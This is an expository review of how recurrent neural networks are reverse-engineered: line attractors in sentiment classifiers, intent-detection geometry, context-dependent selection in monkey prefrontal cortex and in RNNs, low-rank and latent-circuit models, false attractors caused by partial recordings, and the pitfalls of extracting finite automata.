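In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained directly on sentiment labels. They trained plain RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and networks with a single update gate separately on 50,000 IMDB reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and the Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

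Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance of this network's hidden state, far fewer than in an untrained network reading the same reviews. The search for fixed points, with the input set to zero as in the flip-flop study, found about 500 points where the state barely moved. They lay along a single curve whose main direction matched the output weights. From a typical state with no input, the network almost stopped within a few steps. These points form an approximate line attractor. The state can rest nearly anywhere along the line, so its position can store a running total.

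To see how a word changes the total, the researchers linearised the network around each fixed point. Besides the Jacobian $J$ used for the flip-flop, they computed an input Jacobian $J_{\text{inp}}$, which describes the immediate push from a word $x$. The effect of that word $k$ steps later is

$$\Delta h = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\, x\right)$$

Each term is one mode of the linear system. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly a word excites the mode, the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction of the resulting change in the hidden state, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of that change left after $k$ words. For the slowest mode, $r_1$ pointed along the line. The quantity $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ had one sign for favourable words and the opposite sign for unfavourable words, and was close to zero for neutral ones.

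A mode decays with a time constant of $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ words. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so $\lambda_1$ is about 0.999. Over an average Yelp review, about 175 words, this mode keeps about 84% of the first word's contribution. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 words and would keep about 17%. Most of the others decay within a few words.

### One review, word by word

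An example is the review "The soup was delicious but the waiter was not good." The state starts at position 0 on the line, where the output favours neither verdict. With values invented for illustration, "delicious" pushes the position by +2, "good" by +1 and every other word by 0. Between words, the position is multiplied by 0.999.

| Words read | Push along the line | Position if each word counts separately | Position if "not" reverses "good" |
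|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| delicious | +2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| but the waiter was | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| not | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| good | +1, or −1 after "not" | 2.99 | 0.99 |

The basic line account treats the network as a counter of positive and negative words and almost ignores their order. Its weakness is that if each word counts separately, the complaint about the waiter makes the review more favourable.

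Much of sentiment classification can be done nearly as well without word order. On IMDB, a "bag of words" classifier, which ignores word order, scored 88.53% and beat all four recurrent architectures. On Yelp, it scored 93.37%, below the GRU's 95.84%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks gained their few points by handling phrases such as "not bad", but they had not found out how the networks did this.

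Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, later looked for the missing mechanism. Shuffling the words of the test reviews reduced the accuracy of their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp, by about 4%, bringing it close to that of the bag of words. They then looked for words that change how the network processes the next word. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much the input Jacobian after that word differed from the one on the line. Words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" produced large changes, as did "two" and "poisoning", which are harder to explain.

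These words push the state *off* the line. While the state is off the line, the next word has a different effect on the output. The state then returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps. In the example, "not" leaves the position at 1.99 but moves the state to where "good" pushes it the other way.

The detour shows up in two directions perpendicular to the line, not in the two leading principal components, where most people would look. The perpendicular directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance among the states that modifiers produce. Negators lay on one side of the plane they form and intensifiers on the other.

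The best causal evidence for this mechanism comes from an artificial language in which "not" reverses the next four words and "extremely" doubles the next one. The state stayed off the line for four steps after "not" and one step after "extremely". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of a word's effect that lay in the modifier directions, the modification disappeared. For real reviews, they added similar modifier effects to a bag-of-words model and recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage, which strongly supports the idea that modifiers account for the gap.

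### How well the linear account predicts the network

The linear account can't replace the network, although the worked review uses it as if it could. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the account one word at a time, starting from the LSTM's true state and linearising around the nearest fixed point. The predicted next state differed from the true one by about 10% of the true state's length. When the linear system ran over many words without correction, it drifted away from the LSTM and was a much worse classifier.

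Even the 10% figure is hard to judge, because it measures the error relative to the length of the state rather than the distance the state moved. If a state has length 10 and a typical word moves it by 1, predicting no movement also gives an error of about 10%. Comparing the linear prediction with this trivial one would show how much the linearisation contributes.

A linear model trained on the task from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM. So a linear system can do most of the task, and the poor classification must come from errors in the approximation. This doesn't show that the LSTM works the same way, because the linear model was trained separately. The evidence for the line is better. In nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, the hypothesis correctly predicted where the fixed points would lie, how slowly the state would drift along them and which way words would push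 it. One exception was a plain RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

### A unit and a direction are different claims

A unit is one entry of the hidden state, and a direction is a weighted combination of entries, usually all of them. Every unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest, so the claim that sentiment lies in one unit is more specific than the claim that it lies along one direction. The line attractor explanation adds the claim that the state stays roughly where the words have moved it, which need not be true for sentiment to be read accurately from a unit.

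The two findings concern different networks, so they don't contradict each other. Radford and colleagues studied a byte-level language model trained without labels, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied word-level classifiers trained with labels. Both findings could hold even in a single network, if the line ran along the axis of one unit.

Setting one unit to 0 can show whether the line is spread across several units or runs along a single one. Suppose a network has four units, its output is half their sum, and the line runs in the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). A favourable review leaves the state at (1, 1, 1, 1), with an output of 2. Setting the first unit to 0 lowers the output to 1.5, which is still favourable, while moving the state back along the line to the origin lowers it to 0. If the line instead runs along the first unit and the output equals that unit, a favourable review leaves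 the state at (2, 0, 0, 0). The output is again 2, but setting the first unit to 0 now lowers it to 0.

In a real network, a researcher could run two opposite interventions on the same favourable review:

- Give the candidate unit the value it has after an unfavourable review, and leave every other unit alone.
- Move all the other units to where they would be at the unfavourable end of the line, and leave the candidate unit alone.

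Only the first change should reverse the verdict if the unit encodes it, and only the second should if a line spread over many units does. To test whether the line is also an attractor, the researcher could push the state along it mid-review, then feed the network neutral words. If it is an attractor, the effect should last for hundreds of words, while the effect of an equally large push in most other directions should fade after a few.

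The effect of fixing a unit depends on how many steps it is fixed for. Suppose a line runs evenly through $n$ units and the network returns the state straight to the line at every step. Setting one unit to 0 once removes only $1/n$ of the state's position along the line. Doing it at every step of a 175-word review leaves $(1 - 1/n)^{175}$ of what the first word contributed, which is 17% for $n = 100$. An ordinary unit would then look essential. Similarly, holding one unit at +1 for long enough pulls all the others towards +1. Radford and colleagues fixed their unit at every step while generating text, so their samples show that the unit can steer the network but not that it has a special role. Fixing other units in the same way would be a useful control.

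Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not remove the line from a running network or move the state along it. Both accounts therefore rest mainly on observations of the networks' activity, though the line account also explains how a network adds up evidence.

### More than two classes: intent detection

A line is enough to represent a choice between two classes. A network with $N$ classes computes $N$ scores, but adding the same amount to all of them does not change the prediction, so only $N - 1$ differences matter. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) found attractors with $N - 1$ dimensions in networks that sort texts into $N$ categories, which means a line when there are two.

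Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied the same approach to intent detection, which means classifying a request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" by what the user wants. They first trained small plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests divided almost equally among seven intents.

Each request traced a path from the starting state to an outer region of the state space, and the end points formed seven compact clusters. Their silhouette score was between 0.72 and 0.83. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Each cluster also lay close to the direction of the output weights for its intent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96 (1 means the same direction).

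Two results fit the theory less well. The theory predicts six dimensions for seven intents, but 95% of the variance often lay in fewer, for example four in a GRU with 20 hidden units. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks encode the task more compactly than expected, but the 95% cut-off may have excluded directions that the output depends on. The networks also had only three to five stable fixed points, so the seven clusters can't each have their own. They may not need one, because the network gives its answer at the last word and the state only has to be in the right region then.

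The second dataset, ATIS, consists of requests for airline information, and the intent of 73.7% of them is to ask about flights. The researchers trained a GRU with 64 hidden units and analysed the 16 intents that appear in both the training and the test data. Its overall accuracy was 93.7%, but accuracy varied widely between intents. Common intents still formed distinct clusters, while most of the rare ones overlapped in one dense region.

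Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues explain the failures with two separate conditions. The network has to bring the requests for an intent into their own region, and the output weights for that intent have to point towards that region. They measure the first with the silhouette score and the second with cosine similarity. The table gives one example of each of their four patterns. The F1 score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

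| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Silhouette | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Requests about flight numbers formed a reasonable cluster, but the output weights were poorly aligned with it. Requests about aircraft overlapped with other intents, but their output weights were aligned well enough to identify many of them. Requests about meals had neither a reasonable cluster nor well-aligned output weights.

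The distinction is useful, but the evidence for the four patterns is thin. Three of the examples have fewer than ten test requests each. The intent "quantity" doesn't fit any of the patterns. It had the highest silhouette score (0.77) and a cosine similarity of 0.88, but an F1 of only 0.55, from three test requests. Cosine similarity also ignores the bias and the length of the output weight vectors, which both affect which intent scores highest.

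The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance. ATIS has more intents than SNIPS and covers a different subject, and the researchers used a larger network with different training settings. They also scored the datasets differently, using the true intents for ATIS but letting an algorithm find the clusters for SNIPS, which favours well-separated groups. Frequency alone doesn't explain the failures either, because "airport" and "distance" each had 20 training examples but F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.33. Removing most of the examples of some SNIPS intents and retraining the same network would test the effect of imbalance more directly.

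The explanation for flight numbers would be easy to test by intervention. If the cluster is sound and only the output weights cause the errors, turning those weights towards the centre of the cluster, without changing the recurrent network, should recover most of the missed requests.

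## A network that chooses which evidence to weigh, and what low-dimensional pictures leave out

A sentiment classifier adds up the evidence from every word it reads. Other decisions require ignoring part of the evidence, and which part can change from one moment to the next. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied such a decision in two macaque monkeys and in an RNN trained on the same task. Several groups have since analysed the task with other methods and disagree about what happens to the ignored evidence.

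The monkeys watched a cloud of coloured, moving dots. A cue showed them whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. When the motion and colour corresponded to different targets, the correct answer for the same dots depended on the cue.

One might expect the brain to filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the area that makes the decision. To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements. Single neurons responded to mixtures of choice, context, motion and colour, so the researchers analysed 1,402 single-unit and multi-unit responses together. They kept the first 12 principal components and used linear regression to find one direction within them for each of the four variables. This is targeted dimension reduction,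 a projection chosen for its relation to the task and not only for its variance. They found no evidence that the irrelevant feature had been filtered out. (In one of the monkeys they could not separate the colour direction from the choice direction.)

### Selection by the recurrent dynamics

The RNN receives noisy motion and colour evidence as two inputs, along with a signal indicating the context. Both kinds of evidence enter the network in both contexts, but only the relevant kind affects its output.

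Mante and colleagues explain this with an approximate line attractor and a "selection vector". The state's position along the line stores a running total, as in the sentiment classifiers. The selection vector, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, determines how far an input moves the state along the line. The network's weights are the same in both contexts, but the context signal moves the units to parts of their response curves with different slopes. This changes the linearised dynamics, which can change the selection vector.

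Consider a network whose state has three coordinates, for choice, motion and colour. In the motion context, let each step multiply the state by

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A pulse of motion evidence moves the state from the origin to (0, 1, 0), and one step later the state is at (1, 0, 0), where it stays. A pulse of colour evidence moves the state to (0, 0, 1), and one step later it is back at the origin. Both pulses are equally visible in the state when they arrive, but only the motion pulse changes the choice. The selection vector is (1, 1, 0). In the colour context, the top row of $J$ would be (1, 0, 1), and the network would store the colour pulse instead.

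The RNN reproduced the main features of the recordings, but it was trained only on the task. It therefore shows that this mechanism can produce such activity, not that monkeys use it. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models directly to recordings from monkeys and found that two mechanisms fit the recordings equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics change with the context and another in which the context subtly changes the inputs.

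### Two mechanisms with the same picture

Zhang, Feng and Min, in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, write the effect of an input $I$ on the choice as $I \cdot s$, where $s$ is the selection vector. The difference in this effect between the relevant and the irrelevant context has two parts:

$$\Delta(I \cdot s) = \Delta I \cdot \bar{s} + \bar{I} \cdot \Delta s$$

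Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the contexts and a bar means the average over them. The term with $\Delta I$ is input modulation, and the term with $\Delta s$ is selection vector modulation.

The invented numbers in the table illustrate why a projection may not distinguish them. The coordinates are choice, colour and a third, unplotted direction.

| What the context changes | Context | Colour pulse | Selection vector | Effect on choice |
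|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | Colour | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Selection vector | Motion | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Input | Colour | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Input | Motion | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The pulse has a colour coordinate of 1 in every row, so a plot of the colour axis looks the same for both mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues likewise found, with trained and handmade networks, that targeted dimension reduction showed the irrelevant input clearly even in networks that relied entirely on input modulation. Mante and colleagues' projections are therefore good evidence that information about the irrelevant feature reaches the prefrontal cortex, but they don't show how the animal avoids using it. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) also found this information in the prefrontal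 cortex, using a different method.

### Low-rank networks

One way to connect activity to wiring is to restrict the wiring. In a rank-one network with $d$ units, two vectors $m$ and $n$ determine the whole recurrent weight matrix:

$$W_h = \frac{1}{d}\, m n^\top, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j n_j \tanh(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ before the nonlinearity. Unit $i$ receives the recurrent input $m_i \kappa$, so the units influence one another only through the number $\kappa$. A network of 100 units has 10,000 recurrent weights, but the 200 entries of one pair of vectors determine them all. A rank-two network has two pairs of vectors, and its units influence one another through two numbers.

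Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fit these networks to recorded activity. They adjust $m$, $n$ and the input weights until each model unit follows the activity of one recorded unit, and raise the rank only if the fit improves noticeably. Because the units match one to one, a prediction about a model unit is also a prediction about its counterpart in the original.

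Valente and colleagues first tried the method on networks whose weights they knew. For a rank-one network trained on the context task, the fitted weights had a correlation of only 0.57 with the true ones. The part of $n$ perpendicular to $m$ and to the input vectors has no effect on the dynamics, and once they removed it, the correlation was 0.99. But on a task that required comparing two stimuli across a delay, the correlation was only 0.63, although the model explained 98% of the variance in the activity. A model can therefore reproduce a network's activity almost perfectly with substantially different weights.

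They then applied the method to networks trained on the context task with no limit on rank. A rank-one model reproduced these networks' activity accurately. Although fitted only to the activity, it also performed the task when connected to the original output weights. Truncating the original weight matrix to its strongest modes worked much less well and needed a rank of four or five for similar accuracy.

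The rank-one model contained two populations of units that received strong context signals. Each context signal changes the slopes at which the two populations operate, in opposite directions, and so determines which evidence gets through. If this is right, silencing one population should impair the network's performance in one context but not the other. Valente and colleagues silenced the same units in the original network and found the predicted pattern. The simplified model therefore revealed populations in the original network that were not apparent from its weights alone.

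The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one models to Mante and colleagues' recordings and tested them on eight held-out task conditions out of 72. The R² was 0.66 for one monkey and 0.57 for the other. Before fitting, they had reduced the recordings to 12 principal components and subtracted each neuron's average over conditions, so these figures measure the fit to the processed data rather than to the raw activity. Most of the models' units could be silenced without much effect on the task (570 of 727 in the model for one monkey), but nobody silenced the corresponding neurons in the animals.

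A good rank-one fit also cannot rule out selection vector modulation, because Zhang and colleagues show that rank-one networks allow only input modulation. Their result depends on describing the state by the units' outputs, $\tanh(x)$. If $g_i$ is the slope of unit $i$, the selection vector in these variables is proportional to $n$, which is fixed, and the input has entries $g_i I_i$, which change with the context. If we use the activations $x$ instead, the input is fixed and the selection vector has entries proportional to $g_i n_i$. Either way, the effect on the choice is proportional to $\sum_i g_i n_i I_i$. So in a rank-one network, the two mechanisms can be the same mechanism described in different variables. The difference is more substantial in a rank-three network that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, where evidence passes through an intermediate stage before it reaches the accumulator.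 In that network, the selection vector changes with the context even when the state is described by the units' outputs.

### Finding the weights that matter

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, looked for a small, sufficient part of the original weight matrix instead of using a low-rank model, which is a separate network. They trained 20 networks of 100 units on the context task and another 20 to produce sine waves.

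Fewer than ten principal components captured over 95% of the variance in the networks' activity, but the weights looked much less simple. When Krause and colleagues rebuilt one network's recurrent matrix from its singular value decomposition, adding the strongest modes first, they needed 88 of the 100 modes to restore its performance on the context task. Performance also changed abruptly as they added modes. With 60 modes, the network answered correctly in the conditions they examined, but adding the 61st made it choose wrongly on some trials. The added mode slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, and the network couldn't recover.

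They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the next state. Removing a direction $a$ (a vector of length 1) from the weight matrix $W$ gives

$$\hat{W} = W - a a^\top W$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories.
2. At each state, find the direction whose removal changes the next state most, then repeat with directions perpendicular to those already found.
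3. Weight these directions by the size of the change, pool them over all the states, and extract the main directions by singular value decomposition. These are the operative dimensions.
4. Rebuild the weight matrix from the first few operative dimensions and test the network.

The table shows how many dimensions were needed. Column dimensions describe the recurrent input to the units, and row dimensions describe the activity that the weights multiply. The numbers for the strongest modes come from one example network per task, and the others are based on averages across 20 networks.

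| Task | Strongest modes | Operative column dimensions | Operative row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent choice | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

A short calculation explains most of the difference. If the units' outputs at some state are $r$, removing $a$ changes the next state by an amount proportional to $|a^\top W r|$. This is largest when $a$ points along $Wr$, the recurrent input at that state. The operative column dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input during the task. The singular values of $W$ do not depend on which activity occurs. A mode with singular value 1 contributes 5 to the recurrent input if the activity along its input direction is 5, which is more than a mode with singular value 10 contributes if the activity along its input direction is always zero.

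Operative dimensions are therefore also ranked by size, but by the size of the recurrent input rather than the weights, and a large recurrent input need not matter for the output. Krause and colleagues found that adding the first few dimensions often made performance worse, because those dimensions mattered mostly late in the trial and the ones that mattered early were still missing. The better evidence for the method is that the rebuilt networks work, although the criterion was generous: "original performance" allowed up to four times the full network's error.

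The result also suggests that counting the strongest modes can overstate how many dimensions a network needs. Hawes and Nolan also added modes in order of strength, so their track-running agent might have needed fewer than 224 dimensions if they had chosen different directions.

Krause and colleagues also computed operative dimensions separately for each context. A network rebuilt from one context's dimensions did poorly in the other context. But dimensions computed from trials with one choice worked fairly well for trials with the other. The networks therefore seem to use different parts of their weights to select motion and colour, but much the same parts to accumulate evidence for either choice.

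The method depends on which states are sampled. Dimensions computed from random states gave much worse performance for the same rank. Weights that are unnecessary along the usual trajectories may matter for unfamiliar inputs, so the 15 dimensions are enough for the tested task but not necessarily for everything the original network can do.

### A small circuit inside a large network

None of these methods directly shows which task variables influence one another. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small circuit whose nodes stand for the variables themselves:

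$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}\,x$$

The vector $y$ contains the activity of the large network, and $x$ contains the activity of the circuit's nodes. The matrix $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length 1, each giving the large network's activity pattern that corresponds to one node. The inputs are $u$, the outputs are $z$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. The fit has to match both the activity and the output, and the nodes can interact through $w_{\text{rec}}$, unlike in targeted dimension reduction.

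Langdon and Engel trained an RNN with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on the context task and fitted a circuit with eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on test data. Its motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes, and its colour-context node inhibits the motion nodes. The circuit therefore suppresses irrelevant evidence before it can drive a choice, which earlier projections had seemed to rule out.

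A circuit that performs the task and fits the activity could still be the wrong circuit, so Langdon and Engel checked their circuit against the RNN's weights. If the description is exact and the two models use the same nonlinearity, then $Q^\top W_{\text{rec}}\,Q = w_{\text{rec}}$, where $W_{\text{rec}}$ is the RNN's recurrent matrix. The two sides had a correlation of 0.89, although they had fitted the circuit only to activity and outputs.

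The same relation translates a change to one connection in the circuit into a change to the RNN. To alter the connection from node $j$ to node $i$, one adds a multiple of $q_i q_j^\top$ to $W_{\text{rec}}$, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. This small change to many weights tests one proposed connection. Langdon and Engel made two such changes:

- They weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. As predicted, colour began to influence the RNN's choices when it should have judged only motion.
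- They weakened the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node. As predicted, the RNN chose right less often in the colour context.

A third intervention shows why projections had missed the suppression. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the strength of the motion evidence from the RNN's activity. Motion looked equally strong in both contexts along the decoder's axis, but it was weak along the circuit's motion axis when it was irrelevant. Pushing the activity along the circuit's axis shifted the RNN's choices, while an equal push along the decoder's axis had little effect.

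Two units are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose unit A carries the motion evidence only in the motion context and drives the choice, while unit B carries it in both contexts but has no outgoing connections. A decoder that has to read motion in both contexts will use only B, because B's signal is always accurate. The decoded signal will show no suppression of the motion evidence, and pushing the activity along the decoder's axis will not change the choice.

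Langdon and Engel trained 200 RNNs on the task and found three clusters of solutions, all of which inhibited the irrelevant evidence. They also found the selection vector mechanism in their networks, and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. If so, Mante and colleagues' description of the dynamics can be correct even though the irrelevant evidence is suppressed. However, all these networks kept excitatory and inhibitory units separate, which might favour a solution based on inhibition.

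The question is less settled for monkeys. The latent circuit again showed suppression when fitted to Mante and colleagues' recordings, but when Langdon and Engel set $w_{\text{rec}}$ to zero, they found less suppression in the same recordings. The data therefore contain both kinds of representation, and nobody has pushed the animals' activity along either axis to see which one drives behaviour. Langdon and Engel did test the prediction that, if suppression prevents mistakes, it should be weaker when the animal makes one. On trials where motion and colour pointed to opposite choices, the irrelevant evidence was less suppressed before errors than before correct answers in both monkeys. This supports the suppression account, but the recordings cannot establish whether weaker suppression caused the errors.

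### False attractors from missing neurons

Recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the neurons in most brain circuits. Valente and colleagues found that rank-one models fitted to only 1% of a trained network's units still reproduced its activity well. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that fits partial recordings well can still describe the wrong mechanism.

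They simulated two networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which holds the total because a pattern of activity sustains itself. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself. The chain retains an input only for as long as the signal takes to travel along it.

Qian and colleagues fitted a linear dynamical model with five hidden variables to the activity of 5% of the neurons in each network. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and the method identified both networks as line attractors. In each model, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next slowest. Earlier work had taken a ratio of two as a sign of an approximate line attractor.

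The error arises because a neuron in the chain stays active as long as earlier neurons keep supplying input. If those neurons are missing from the data, a model with few variables can match the slow activity only by making some of it sustain itself, because activity in a short chain fades quickly.

The effect is easy to calculate for a literal chain of neurons in which each receives independent noise and only the last is recorded. With a very long recording, Qian and colleagues' formula for the fitted weights reduces to the covariance between the last neuron and the one before it, divided by the last neuron's variance. The table shows the result when every neuron has the same time constant $\tau$ and every connection has weight 1.

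| Neurons in the chain | True self-connection | Fitted self-connection | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $\tau$ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | $3.5\tau$ |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | $11.3\tau$ |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | $35.7\tau$ |

A self-connection of exactly 1 would hold a value forever. The longer the hidden part of the chain, the more the recorded neuron looks like a perfect memory, even though it has no self-connection.

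When the full network was an approximate line attractor with symmetric weights, the model fitted to a partial recording recovered it. But a chain can produce the same result, so a fit that shows a line attractor is weak evidence that the full network has one. Models fitted to some low-rank networks also showed false attractors, and those fitted to nonlinear networks could contain stable fixed points or repeating cycles that the full network lacked.

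### Data and interventions that would expose the error

The most direct test is to perturb the recorded neurons and measure how quickly the effect fades. In the 100-neuron chain, a perturbation to the last neuron alone falls to 5% of its original size after $3\tau$. The fitted model matches that neuron's slow activity when it is undisturbed, but predicts that 77% of the perturbation will remain after the same time.

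The push has to be precise. If the stimulation also moves the 99 unrecorded neurons by the same amount, they will keep feeding the recorded one, and its activity will stay near the new level for dozens of time constants. A poorly targeted experiment would then seem to confirm the false attractor. Recording during stimulation can also be difficult. In data from electrodes in the human brain, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) excluded the channels at the stimulated sites because their signals were saturated. It gives conditions under which a model can still recover the hidden dynamics up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift. One condition is that the data contain periods without stimulation for every set of excluded channels.

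Recording more neurons helps too, especially those that supply the input. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, reconstructions from very sparse samples can differ widely from the truth even when the researcher knows the system's equations and the weights of the observed neurons. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests whether models can recover the hidden variables of a standard neuron model from current and voltage. Additional current data made the fits more consistent, but this did not establish that they had recovered the dynamics.

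A wiring diagram can rule out some false mechanisms without any stimulation. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish, whose true circuit was known. In that circuit, one population of neurons depended on input from another. The best model fitted without wiring information largely missed this input and relied instead on false recurrent dynamics within the receiving population. After a strong push, this model oscillated when the true circuit did not, and its activity decayed at the wrong rates. Another model received a list of the connections between the two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered the connections' signs and relative sizes, and closely followed the true circuit's return from the same push.

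## Networks that imitate state machines, and whether the extracted machine is really there

The false attractor in the feedforward chain appeared because some neurons were not recorded. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but they still have to choose how to describe the recordings, and this choice can also make the network appear to have structure that it lacks. This is an old problem in the study of networks that imitate finite automata.

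A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. If it ends in a state marked "accepting", it accepts the string. Two states are enough, for example, to check whether a string has an even number of 1s, because the automaton only has to switch state at every 1. A small automaton would be an excellent explanation of an RNN that accepts or rejects strings, because people can read it, check it by hand and work out its answer for a string of any length.

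### Dividing the hidden state into regions

The usual way to extract an automaton is to divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a version that Omlin and Giles published in 1996:

1. Divide the range of every hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a region.
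2. Start in the region that contains the network's initial hidden state.
3. Take one hidden state from the region, feed the network each possible symbol, and record which region the next hidden state falls in.
4. Do the same for every new region until no new ones appear.
5. Mark a region as accepting if the network accepts at the hidden state taken from it.

Dividing the range of each of $d$ units into $q$ intervals gives $q^d$ regions, so 50 units with two intervals each give about $10^{15}$. Other researchers instead record many hidden states and group them into clusters. Both methods require choosing the number of intervals or clusters before the extraction starts. The third step is also risky because it follows only one hidden state per region, so it doesn't test whether the other states in that region would move to a different one.

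### One update rule, several machines

A network with one linear unit shows how much depends on the division. It starts at 0, reads a symbol $s$ that is 0 or 1, and updates its state by

$$x' = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{s}{2}$$

The state is always at least 0 and less than 1. A 1 adds ½ to the state if it is the latest symbol, ¼ if it is the one before, and so on. After the string 110, for instance, the state is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary, where the digits after the point are the symbols from newest to oldest.

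Suppose a researcher cuts the range into two equal regions. A 0 always leads to the lower half and a 1 to the upper half, so this gives a two-state machine that remembers the latest symbol. With four equal regions, the latest two symbols determine the region, which gives a four-state machine that remembers two symbols. Eight regions would give a machine that remembers three, and each further doubling would add one more symbol, without limit.

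Three equal regions produce a different kind of machine:

| Current region | Next region after 0 | Next region after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | Lower third | Middle third |
| Middle third | Lower third | Upper third |
| Upper third | Middle third | Upper third |

This is a counter with three levels. It goes up at every 1 and down at every 0, and stays put when it can go no further. All three machines are exact: for a given input, every hidden state in a region moves to the same next region. An uneven division may not be exact. If the cut is at 0.3, the states 0.4 and 0.8 are in the same region, but a 0 takes 0.4 to 0.2, below the cut, and 0.8 to 0.4, above it. A method that follows one hidden state per region would still draw an arrow for this transition, which would be wrong for some of the states.

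The network's output can determine which machine is correct. If the network accepts whenever $x$ is at least ½, the two-state machine is always correct, and the four-state machine has two more states than it needs. If it accepts whenever $x$ is at least ⅓, the smallest correct machine is the counter. If the output is $x$ itself, no finite automaton can reproduce it.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that a finite-state description may depend more on how the observer divides up the hidden states than on the network itself. He started from automata theory, where two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. A region of hidden states need not meet this condition, since two points that are close together now may not stay close.

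One of his examples is the rule that doubles $x$ and drops the whole-number part, with the interval from 0 to 1 divided into three equal regions. In the lowest region, 0.1 moves to 0.2 and stays in the region, while 0.2 moves to 0.4 and leaves it. The extracted machine therefore looks random, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller equal regions don't help, because each step doubles a region's width, so the result always covers two regions.

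Kolen found the same behaviour in a network of three tanh units with no input. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole range of the network's activity.

His other argument concerns a point moving in a circle at constant speed. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes "r" or "l" depending on whether it is right or left of a dividing line. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's of nearly equal length. If the observer pools the records of many points with different speeds, the runs can have any length, and checking that they match requires counting without limit. No finite automaton can do this, so describing the pooled record requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful. If the observer divides the circle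 into three regions instead of two, even a context-free grammar is too weak, although the motion has not changed.

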